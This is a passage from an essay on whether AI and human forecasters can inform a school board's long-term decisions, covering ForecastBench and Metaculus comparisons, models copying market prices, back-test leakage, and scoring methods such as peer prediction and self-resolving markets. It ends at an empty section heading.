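Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but parts of the objection are strong. The superforecasters worked largely alone and forecast once, but they normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment also says that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are dataset questions that favour a machine with quick access to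 the numbers.

Other features of the comparison favour the humans. According to a comment on the ForecastBench update by Bastani and colleagues, the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member, so comparing it with a single model is unfair. This matters less for Cassi, which combines several models.

ForecastBench scores from different months are not comparable, even for the same forecaster. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, and Cassi's was 76.6. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the superforecasters' fall to the formula that converts adjusted scores into these index scores. Their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed, but harder questions had joined the pool, which lowered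 everyone's index score.

### Fresh questions for both sides

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline in its FutureEval tournaments. A team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answers the same questions as the bots in the same week. The ten bots with the best results on other questions form the opposing team. The Pros can see each other's forecasts and discuss them, as Good Judgment says superforecasters should. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

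The score on each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The table takes the results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and converts each score into the probability the bots would have given on a question where the Pros gave 70 percent.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 70% |
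|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but not in either of the last two. For the spring, Metaculus gives a margin of error from −4.87 to +2.37, so the data are consistent with a modest lead for the Pros or a small one for the bots. The teams had only 99 questions in common that season, and all of them settled by May.

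Wilson's summer results are less favorable to individual bots. When Pros and bots competed individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten reports that in spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. He still regards the cup results as exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

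De Neufville also now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe. People use it partly because detailed analysis takes too long, and a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This research advantage is largest where records exist and the only work is finding and reading them.

The evidence for the board's first claim is therefore strong. On questions that settle within a few months, good combinations of AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best humans and much cheaper.

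### Copying the market

The institute shows forecasters the market price along with each market question, so a forecaster can score well by repeating the price. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus examined 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench market questions and found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored significantly worse than the market price. None reliably beat it under a standard that allows for the number of tests, which Dominus used because some of the 527 would beat the price by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and each would count as beating the market if it were the only forecaster tested. Dominus takes these two results seriously because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis.

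The institute scores forecasters against the price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they "were handed". The price they saw was from ten days earlier and was modestly less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077). Switching to the older price helps most forecasters little. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 still scored no better than someone who had submitted the price they saw.

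The institute also ran its own basic models on the same questions, once with the price and once without. The typical index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and always answering 50 percent would score close to 51.5. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, better than the models did with it.

No market exists for whether a district's preschool will raise its pupils' earnings. If an AI forecaster gets most of its accuracy from market prices, its record on market questions greatly overstates how well it will forecast for the board. The 51.5 figure is probably too pessimistic, because the basic models lacked the search tools and careful procedures of a system like Cassi's. An AI's forecasts can also resemble the price without copying it, since two good forecasters with the same evidence should often agree. The superforecasters also saw and used prices, and one wrote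 that the current price of 36 percent seemed about right.

The Metaculus tournaments are somewhat better evidence of independent skill because they hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots. But a bot can still look up betting odds elsewhere on popular subjects, such as when OpenAI will go public. A cleaner test for the board would use only questions with no published prices or forecasts.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't improve on it. The system wrote in explaining one forecast that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its superforecasters on 16 races, against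 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three did. One correct view about how the country was leaning could explain much of that, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

### Answers that leak into back-tests

Live tests are slow because each question has to settle first. A *back-test* is faster: researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and tell it to forecast as if it didn't know the outcomes. But the model may have read the answer during training, and telling it to ignore the answer doesn't remove what it learned. The answer can also leak in through web searches, since a page with an old date may contain later edits.

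In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety announced a system that had slightly beaten the Metaculus crowd on 177 questions that had already settled, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The researcher Danny Halawi didn't find the same advantage on a different set of questions, and critics suspected that the system's search tool had let in articles published after the forecast date. The system also came out ahead only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its probabilities, and they had not applied one to the crowd's.

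Dates can also bias the comparison against the model. A market price reflects news up to the last day, whereas a model without search tools has no information from after its training data ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the last market price before its training cutoff. For the models with the earliest cutoffs, this wasn't possible in 26 percent of the markets, so the researchers used a substitute price.

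Leakage is a small problem when researchers can use questions that settle next month, but it prevents them from testing 25-year forecasts against past outcomes. To test whether an AI system could have predicted the earnings of children who started preschool in 2001, researchers would need a capable model whose training data contained nothing about the years since. Current models were trained on text about the financial crisis, the pandemic and quite possibly the preschool studies themselves. The alternative is to record a system's forecasts now and check them in 2051, when nobody will be using that system.

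### Forecasts over decades

Humans have a few long forecasting records, because researchers kept predictions that people made decades ago. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for countries acquiring nuclear weapons or national borders changing over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

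The last finding gives the board some support, since it suggests that a real short-run advantage on a subject can persist. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. On such questions, anyone who predicts no change will usually be right.

Superforecasters got their name in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

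A much larger study, published in October 2026, covers about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts looked hours to years ahead and that events happened about as often as forecasters predicted, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas had systematic biases. Forecasts can match the observed rates and still be of little use. If about 30 percent of preschool programmes raise earnings, a forecaster who gives every programme a 30 percent chance will be well calibrated but won't help the board choose which one to fund.

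Forecasts are likely to be less accurate over longer periods because unpredictable changes add up. If an outcome moves by random, unrelated amounts each month, the typical error of even the best forecast grows with the square root of the number of months, so after 25 years (300 months) it would be about 17 times the one-month error. Forecasting how much pupils will earn in 2051 would be hard for this reason, since their earnings depend on inflation, recessions and everything else that happens to the economy.

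The board only needs the difference in earnings between children who attend the preschool and those who don't. A recession in 2050 would lower both groups' pay, so most of the resulting forecast error would cancel out. A change in how much employers value the skills learned in preschool would still cause error, because it would affect the two groups differently.

AI itself could cause such a change, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months. A single miss like this could be chance, but a run of errors in the same direction suggests a bias. Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated AI forecasters.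 Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. Five months later an AI system outranked them on market questions.

Alexander adds that some experts don't think AI is an exception. If they are right, forecasters may make similar errors in any rapidly changing field. Either way, a short-run record from more stable subjects is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for the 2050s will be.

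### Can forecasters predict what a policy will do?

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but the board needs to know what its money would change. The best evidence on how well people can predict that comes from forecasts of experimental results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied 100 projects on a website where researchers post experiments and collect predictions before the results are out. The site had gathered 53,298 forecasts. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, so the board would gain little by favoring the most confident ones.

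In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Nicholas Otis tested something closer to the board's question, whether academic experts could tell which of two policies had the larger effect in an experiment. Only 65 percent of individual experts chose correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The average forecast of 30 experts was correct 86 percent of the time. Averaging helps because experts' errors often offset one another.

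Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share, such as a tendency to overestimate effects. This error does little harm if the board only needs a correct ranking, as in the Optimism trial, but a board that funds every programme with a predicted gain of at least 3 percent would fund some that fall short. A board could correct for the usual overestimate, but it would need results from experiments like its own to learn how large that overestimate is.

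Few experiments have run long enough to test predictions of late effects. David Rhys Bernard led a study in which 511 people made 25,980 forecasts about seven randomized trials, each of which had followed its participants for at least five years. This is the right kind of test for the board, but a surprising result in one trial would make hundreds of forecasters wrong at once, so the study has closer to seven independent tests than 25,980. Five years is also only a fifth of the wait for the board's earnings data.

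An encouraging early result for AI forecasters comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 survey experiments on Americans. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was at least as high for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so leaked answers can't explain it. Like the human experts, GPT-4 predicted effects that were too large. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well do better. But these experiments mostly measured how people answered questions shortly after reading a message, and predicting those answers is a different task from predicting how a year of preschool affects someone's pay at 30.

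Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. The AI systems sometimes seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

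Even a good conditional forecast includes decision selection bias, as the stimulus bill showed. The experts suggested removing this bias by combining many conditional forecasts. An AI system could list ten yes-or-no facts that might affect both the decision and the outcome, such as whether there is a recession, and forecast the result of each choice under all 1,024 combinations. Averaging these forecasts, weighted by each combination's overall probability rather than its probability given the decision, would yield a causal estimate. No human panel would make that many forecasts, but an AI system could at a higher cost. The method depends on the list including every fact that matters, and according to Alexander nobody has studied how well it works.

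The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them measure exactly what the decision caused, even hundreds of turns later. A school board can't replay its decisions this way. An AI forecaster that failed to separate cause from correlation in Freeciv would be a poor choice for the board. Success would be weaker evidence that the forecaster could help the board, because the game's rules are fixed and the economy may work differently by the 2050s.

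## Scoring forecasts of outcomes that are hard to measure

Every accuracy record so far comes from questions that someone could settle by looking up a share price, an election result or an experimental finding. A school board that wants its pupils to live good lives has no comparable result to score forecasts against.

### Why an outcome can be hard to measure

An outcome can be late, costly to measure, disputed in meaning, or impossible to observe. Adult earnings have only the first of these problems. Loneliness is costly to measure because no office records it, so the board would have to pay interviewers to find and question former pupils. Civic trust is cheap to survey, but people dispute what should count. Trust in neighbours may rise while trust in the courts falls, and a citizen who stops trusting a corrupt police force may simply be well informed.

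The value of basic research has all four problems. A discovery may go unused for 50 years, and tracing its influence is expensive. People disagree about the value of knowledge that is never used. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, and another laboratory might have made the same discovery a year later. The effect of any single policy is unobservable for the same reason.

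Some outcomes also prevent the forecaster from being paid. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024) gives the example of a firm that asks an expert how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The expert is paid only if the firm survives, so they earn the most by reporting a probability of zero, whatever the real risk. Rewards for forecasting global catastrophes have the same problem.

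### What a judge does to a score

When no record answers the question, the board can appoint a judge. Suppose a retired head teacher will decide in five years whether a programme was good for its pupils. A forecaster thinks it is 70 percent likely to be good. She also knows that the judge calls good programmes good 90 percent of the time and bad ones good 40 percent of the time, perhaps because cheerful classrooms impress him. The chance that he will call this one good is

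$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.4=0.75.$$

When a judge decides the outcome, a forecaster's Brier score depends only on the verdict, so if she thinks the judge is 75 percent likely to rule yes, her best report is 75 percent. The scoring rule rewards her for honestly forecasting the judge's verdict, even if she thinks the true answer has a different probability.

This does little harm if the judge has the same error rates for every programme. A forecaster with belief *p* reports 0.4 + 0.5*p*, so better programmes still get higher forecasts. The board could work out from a forecast of 75 percent that the forecaster's belief was 70 percent if it knew the judge's error rates, but it can't measure those without some other way of telling which programmes were good.

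The ranking can be wrong if the judge favours some programmes over others. Suppose another programme is only 60 percent likely to be good, but its operator writes polished reports. The judge would call it good 95 percent of the time if it were good and 60 percent of the time if it were bad. An honest forecaster should report 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 81 percent, so this programme gets the higher forecast even though it is less likely to be good.

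### Can voters define welfare without arguing about facts?

In Hanson's proposal, a single official welfare index would settle thousands of bets. An index based on GDP alone would leave out loneliness and much else. Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, considers polling people on how happy they are, but their answers would then become political statements, and opponents of the government may call themselves unhappy to make it look bad. Gelman mentions research that found this pattern even when pollsters asked people about their own finances. GDP is harder to distort with such answers.

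Futarchy's slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Tyler Cowen, an economist at Hanson's university, wrote in 2007 that he doubted values and beliefs could be separated so easily. He later told a newspaper that prediction markets have a strong record but that he wouldn't want to run an entire government on them. In *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that one could say the same of elections, courts or a free press. He explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines both people's values and their information, and that he would replace only the part that handles information.

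Hanson's reply that every system of government faces complex problems answers the worry about running a whole government, but it doesn't show that values can be separated from beliefs. Suppose the index combines income with a measure of social connection, and a law allowing more overtime would raise the income part by 3 points and lower the connection part by 2. If income has 60 percent of the weight, the law raises the index by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 point, and traders approve it. If income has 30 percent, the law lowers the index by half a point, and they reject it. Legislators who expect these effects can try to pass or block the law by changing the weights. Even a legislator with no interest in overtime needs beliefs to choose a weight, because how much loneliness matters depends partly on how it affects people's health.

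Hanson's side can fairly reply to the overtime case that the same weights apply to every bill, so a legislator who changes them to pass one law also changes how hundreds of others are judged. That should discourage changing the weights for small gains, but it wouldn't stop a party whose whole programme favours income over social connection.

### Judging one question in ten

A trustworthy judge may be too expensive to use on every outcome. The board might trust a panel that spent a month on each programme, but be unable to pay for 200 months of its work. It can ask for forecasts on all 200 programmes, then draw 20 at random and have the panel judge only those.

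Forecasters still have an incentive to report honestly when each forecast has only a small chance of being scored. Lehmann points out that this chance multiplies the expected score by a constant, which doesn't change which report is best. But if the chance is one in ten, expected pay falls by nine-tenths and forecasters have less reason to do research, so the board should also multiply the payments by ten.

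Suppose the board pays $100 × (1 − Brier score). A forecaster who thinks a favourable verdict is 70 percent likely, and reports that forecast, earns $91 if the verdict is favourable and $51 if it isn't, which averages $79. If the panel judges one question in ten and the board multiplies payments by ten, she earns $910 or $510 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The average is still $79, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much her pay typically varies, rises from $18 to $244. Over 100 unrelated questions she expects $7,900 either way, but her total would typically vary by about 2 percent if the panel judged every question and by about 31 percent if it judged a tenth of them. Some good forecasters will prefer steadier work, and traders in a market would have to put up ten times the stake.

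As with the preschool lotteries, the board must keep the sample secret until the forecasts are in. Sampling helps when judging every outcome would be too expensive, but it doesn't shorten a 25-year wait or measure an outcome that nobody can observe.

### Sixteen films and one judge

In this method, traders forecast what a trusted person would conclude after studying every case, and the person then studies only a few. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it, building on Hanson's work. Supporters in the cryptocurrency world call it "distilled human judgement".

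Kleros, which runs an arbitration service on Ethereum, tried this with real money in spring 2026. According to Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), 113 people traded in 16 markets, each on a different film. Traders forecast the percentile score that Clément Lesaege, the company's chief technology officer, would give each film on Criticker, a film-rating site. He then watched five of the films.

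| Film | Why he watched it | Market forecast | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | High price | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | High price | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | High price | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

The market's forecasts missed by 32 points on average, Criticker's by 38, and ChatGPT's by about 42 when it had only public information. Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, which had his preferences and rating history, missed by 19. The market came closer than Criticker on only three of the five films, which could easily be luck, though Kleros calls its lead a real signal. Someone who answered 50 for every film would have missed by only about 22. The three films with the highest prices got Lesaege's three lowest ratings.

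Part of the problem was that the settlement rule ranked each film among those Lesaege had rated, rather than all those he had watched. He is more likely to rate films he liked, so an ordinary film ranks lower under this rule. Kleros thinks the forecasts would have been closer if the ranking had included every film he had watched. Traders who understood his taste could still lose money by overlooking this.

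The choice of films also made the market look worse. Lesaege watched three of them because their prices were the highest, and the highest estimates tend to be too high (the optimizer's curse). With only one film drawn at random, the trial can't show how accurate the 16 prices were overall. The random draw also gave traders little reason to correct the prices of the other films, because each film outside the top three had a 1-in-13 chance of being picked and Kleros didn't multiply the payouts to make up for that. In the next round Lesaege chose the candidate films himself, which may remove films he would never have watched, but the random sample is still small.

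### Paying forecasters to predict one another

No judge can observe what would have happened without a research grant. The remaining option for scoring such forecasts is *peer prediction*, which pays forecasters according to how their reports relate to other people's reports.

The crudest way to score answers without measuring the outcome is to pay people for giving the same answer. Lehmann describes a 2004 computer game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored when their labels matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of scoring by typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Paying for matches discourages people from revealing anything that others don't know.

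In 2005 Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed a cleverer payment scheme. Suppose two inspectors each visit a preschool and report "strong" or "weak". Everyone agrees beforehand that half of all preschools are good, and that an inspector gets a strong impression at 80 percent of good ones and 20 percent of bad ones. Given the school's quality, the two impressions are independent.

An inspector with a strong impression should now think the school is 80 percent likely to be good. The chance that the other inspector also had a strong impression is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. After a weak impression it is 32 percent. The board turns each inspector's report into the matching forecast, 68 or 32 percent, and scores it against the other inspector's report. If it pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), the payments are:

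| | Other inspector reports "strong" | Other inspector reports "weak" |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports "strong" | $89.76 | $53.76 |
| Inspector reports "weak" | $53.76 | $89.76 |

An inspector whose impression of the school is "strong" expects to be paid 0.68 × $89.76 + 0.32 × $53.76 = $78.24 for reporting it, and $65.28 for reporting "weak". An honest report thus earns about $13 more on average, even though the board never finds out whether the school was good.

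But this holds only if the other inspector is honest. When a forecaster's pay depends on a real outcome, honesty is best whatever anyone else does. Here, the two inspectors could agree to report "strong" every time and earn $89.76 each without visiting a school. That is $11.52 more than honest inspectors would earn, for reports that contain no information about the schools.

The payments also rely on a *common prior*, meaning that everyone starts from the same beliefs. Suppose one inspector privately thinks that 95 percent of preschools are good. After a weak impression of one preschool, she still thinks it is 83 percent likely to be good and that the other inspector is 70 percent likely to report "strong". She therefore expects a higher payment for reporting "strong", against her own impression.

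Independent impressions matter just as much. If half of all preschools have new buildings, both inspectors could report "strong" for those preschools and no others. Their reports would always match and they would earn $89.76, but the board would learn only which preschools have new buildings. The inspectors might do this without planning it together, if each thinks that new buildings sway the other.

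Lehmann describes the first experiment on peer prediction, in which online workers played a simple version over many rounds. They soon settled on dishonest reports that paid more than honest ones. A control group that received a fixed fee reported more honestly. The setup put peer prediction at a disadvantage, because the game was easy to learn and honesty took no effort. In real forecasting, someone on a fixed fee has no financial reason to spend a day on research.

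### Answers that are surprisingly common

Miller's scheme works only if the board knows the inspectors' starting beliefs. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, infers these beliefs from people's answers. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others share it. Answers that are more common than predicted get high scores.

Suppose a board asks officials whether a research programme was worthwhile. If 40 percent say yes when the average prediction was that 25 percent would, each yes earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 points and each no earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

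An official who thinks the programme was worthwhile has one piece of evidence that others lack, her own opinion. She should therefore expect people who disagree with her to underestimate how common her view is, and expect it to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly is then her best response if everyone else answers honestly. The method needs a large group and a common prior, and as with Miller's scheme, respondents can coordinate on dishonest answers that score at least as well.

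Hardly anyone has tested the scoring formula itself. Prelec suggested that researchers could assure people that honest answers pay best without explaining the formula, and most experiments have done that. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works modestly well. In one study, people gave away 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real, while others said they would give 77 percent when it was hypothetical. A third group, told that honesty paid best, said 47 percent. But a false assurance might have worked just as well, so the result is weak evidence for the formula.

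In *Surprising Popularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that such methods find the truth only when looking for it is the easiest way to coordinate answers. Most people asked for a state's capital will name the city they believe it is, but someone who has found in the legal records that the capital is really another city should still give the usual answer. If organisers repeat the survey, people can copy yesterday's answers. A reader's comment adds that believers in a fringe cure know they are a minority, while most other people underestimate how many believers there are, so the wrong answer would be surprisingly popular. Hanson expects the method to be good at producing standard answers that nobody will be mocked for repeating.

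### Predicting a panel of good forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* is meant to make the truth the obvious answer for forecasters to coordinate on. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong forecasting records into separate teams and pay each forecaster for being close to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work carefully, their best strategy is to work carefully too.

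Karger and colleagues show why forecasters' reputations matter. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three expect the same one of these answers, each has reason to give it, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if one of them is known to always do the modelling, only 500 million can win, assuming that everyone who does the modelling gets the same result.

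Private knowledge is again a problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article should ignore it to score well if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent. But a larger team won't help if none of its members can read the article's language. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number, so the organisers would have to keep the teams anonymous.

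Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast Covid-19 cases, the weather, share prices and similar quantities about four weeks ahead. On a standardised error scale (lower is better), the median score was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for people paid under reciprocal scoring, and −0.34 for people told that nobody would score them. On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than payment for accuracy.

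That is the best result for any of these methods, but Lehmann points out a serious limitation. The people under reciprocal scoring had to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, whom the organisers paid according to the real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people work hard when they have to match experts who are paid this way, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody's pay depends on the real outcomes.

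In another study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid-19 policies would save. They assumed immediate adoption, which avoids decision selection bias. The teams largely agreed. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is enthusiastic about the method but suggests the teams may have agreed simply because anyone ranking these policies might find the same leading paper and report its results.

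In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores for questions about catastrophes. They argue that doing so could save a great many lives even if it improved planning only one to five years ahead.

### Markets that settle on a later forecast

When an outcome can be measured only after a long delay, a market can pay people according to what later traders think. Alexander sketches a chain of five-year markets. A board could open one now on what traders in 2031 will expect the pupils to earn, another in 2031 on what traders in 2036 will expect, and so on until the last market settles on tax records. In an ordinary market, someone who knows that a 50 percent chance should be 52 percent gains only 4 percent in five years, but she might double her money if she could bet on which range the next market's price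 will fall in. Alexander isn't sure that the scheme would work.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, remove the final outcome altogether. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast, *r*, serves as the answer. A trader who moves the forecast from *q*<sub>old</sub> to *q*<sub>new</sub> receives

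$$r\ln\frac{q_{new}}{q_{old}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_{new}}{1-q_{old}}.$$

Suppose a market forecasts whether a research programme was worthwhile, and a trader moves the forecast from 50 to 60 percent. The market scores her change logarithmically against the last forecast and pays $100 per point. If the last forecast is 80 percent, she gains 0.8 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 = 0.10 points, or $10. If it is 40 percent, she loses $6.

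The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, so her estimate should be better informed than any earlier one. An early trader could try to mislead her with a false forecast, but many independent forecasts in between would outweigh it. The last few traders have too few people after them for this safeguard to work, so they receive a flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each trader then does best by forecasting honestly if the others do too. The proof assumes that traders are fully rational, care only about expected pay, and share a common prior. It also assumes that their private evidence is informative but never conclusive, and independent given the true answer. Proofs that ordinary prediction markets produce honest forecasts need most of the same assumptions. The independence assumption fails when, for example, traders have all read the same review article.

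The design partly discourages traders from all repeating the same number, since everyone after the first would earn only the flat fees. But a group that shares its winnings can still profit from colluding, because its total pay depends on how far the market moves from the opening forecast to the last one. Starting from 50 percent, traders who end honestly at 80 percent earn $19 between them at the same rate, while a group that agrees to end at 99 percent earns $64. In a variant that scores each trader against someone a fixed number of places later, traders who alternate between 0 and 100 percent could in theory earn an unlimited amount. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer to score traders against a single final forecast, and say the most important next step is to test the design on real people.

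### Settling on submitted evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026) proposes settling a market on evidence instead of opinions. Its example is a market on which AI model is better at some task. Traders can bet, submit test questions with answers, or both. Once enough questions have come in, the exchange calculates the share each model answered correctly and draws the winner by a lottery weighted towards the model with the higher share.

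If traders submit 100 test questions and model A answers 60 correctly while model B answers 50, A wins with a probability of 73 percent at one setting of the lottery. If the model with more correct answers always won, a single question could decide a close contest, and a trader with money on B might hide questions that B fails. Under the lottery, one question changes the odds only a little. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain at most a small amount by hiding evidence or misreporting a belief. Another AI model would check each submission, and traders could stake money to challenge its decisions.

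Outsiders can inspect the test questions afterwards, whereas the last forecast in a self-resolving market is only someone's opinion. The method suits questions whose evidence comes in small pieces that each clearly favour one side. It suits the question of whether a preschool improves lives less well, because ten studies of the same 100 children would count as ten pieces, and a large trial might count for no more than a small one unless the rules weighted them. The proofs also don't cover cases where traders find evidence for one side much easier to collect.

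### Does skill on gradable questions carry over?

People judge AI forecasters on questions that resolve, and developers can train them only on questions with known answers. Some of the skill should carry over to questions that never resolve, because finding the relevant studies, starting from how often similar projects succeed, and breaking a problem into steps are useful for both. Researchers who trained a small language model on forecasting questions found that its probabilities also became better calibrated on unrelated tests, though those tests had known answers too. Its long-term forecasts also became more consistent with one another.

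Training an AI forecaster on questions with clear answers may also teach it to predict what official sources will publish, because most such questions are about that. If asked whether civic trust will improve, it may forecast the result of the usual survey, even if the board cares about something the survey misses.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI system how likely it was that colds in the United States would halve by 2040, after some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections. The system gave an estimate of 7 percent, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording.

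The agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend much on which company's system Alexander used. If one system had given 7 percent and the other 60, at least one would have been badly wrong. But all three forecasts could share a mistake. Companies usually build such systems on the same few language models, which were trained on much the same text, and the systems search the same web. If published opinion is too pessimistic about new ways to prevent colds, both systems will be too. The superforecaster is a better check, though she can read the same articles. A forecaster who knew only that most ambitious projects fail would also have given a low number.

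Asking more systems adds little evidence if they usually miss in the same direction. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a thousand of them reduces the typical error by only about 11 percent compared with using one. The board can estimate this correlation from questions that have already settled. Correlated errors would also undermine peer prediction among AI systems, because two copies of one model can give matching answers without communicating.

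Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch put the probability at 1 percent and Preseen at 2.2 percent. Although the estimates differ by only 1.2 percentage points, a donor who trusted Preseen would value work on the treaty more than twice as highly as one who trusted FutureSearch. Alexander, whose own movement is working for such a treaty, didn't accept either number. He thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had done well, and admitted that this was an awkward time to start doubting them. His doubt and his unease about it are both reasonable, since nobody has shown how far the systems' skill extends beyond those questions.

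A board can partly test whether an AI system's forecasting skill carries over to outcomes that are hard to measure. It could ask the system how lonely the former pupils of 100 schools are, then pay interviewers to measure this for ten of the schools, chosen at random. If the system is about as accurate for those ten as it is on ordinary questions, its skill carries over to at least one outcome missing from official records. The test wouldn't cover outcomes that nobody can observe.

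### Checking forecasts against one another

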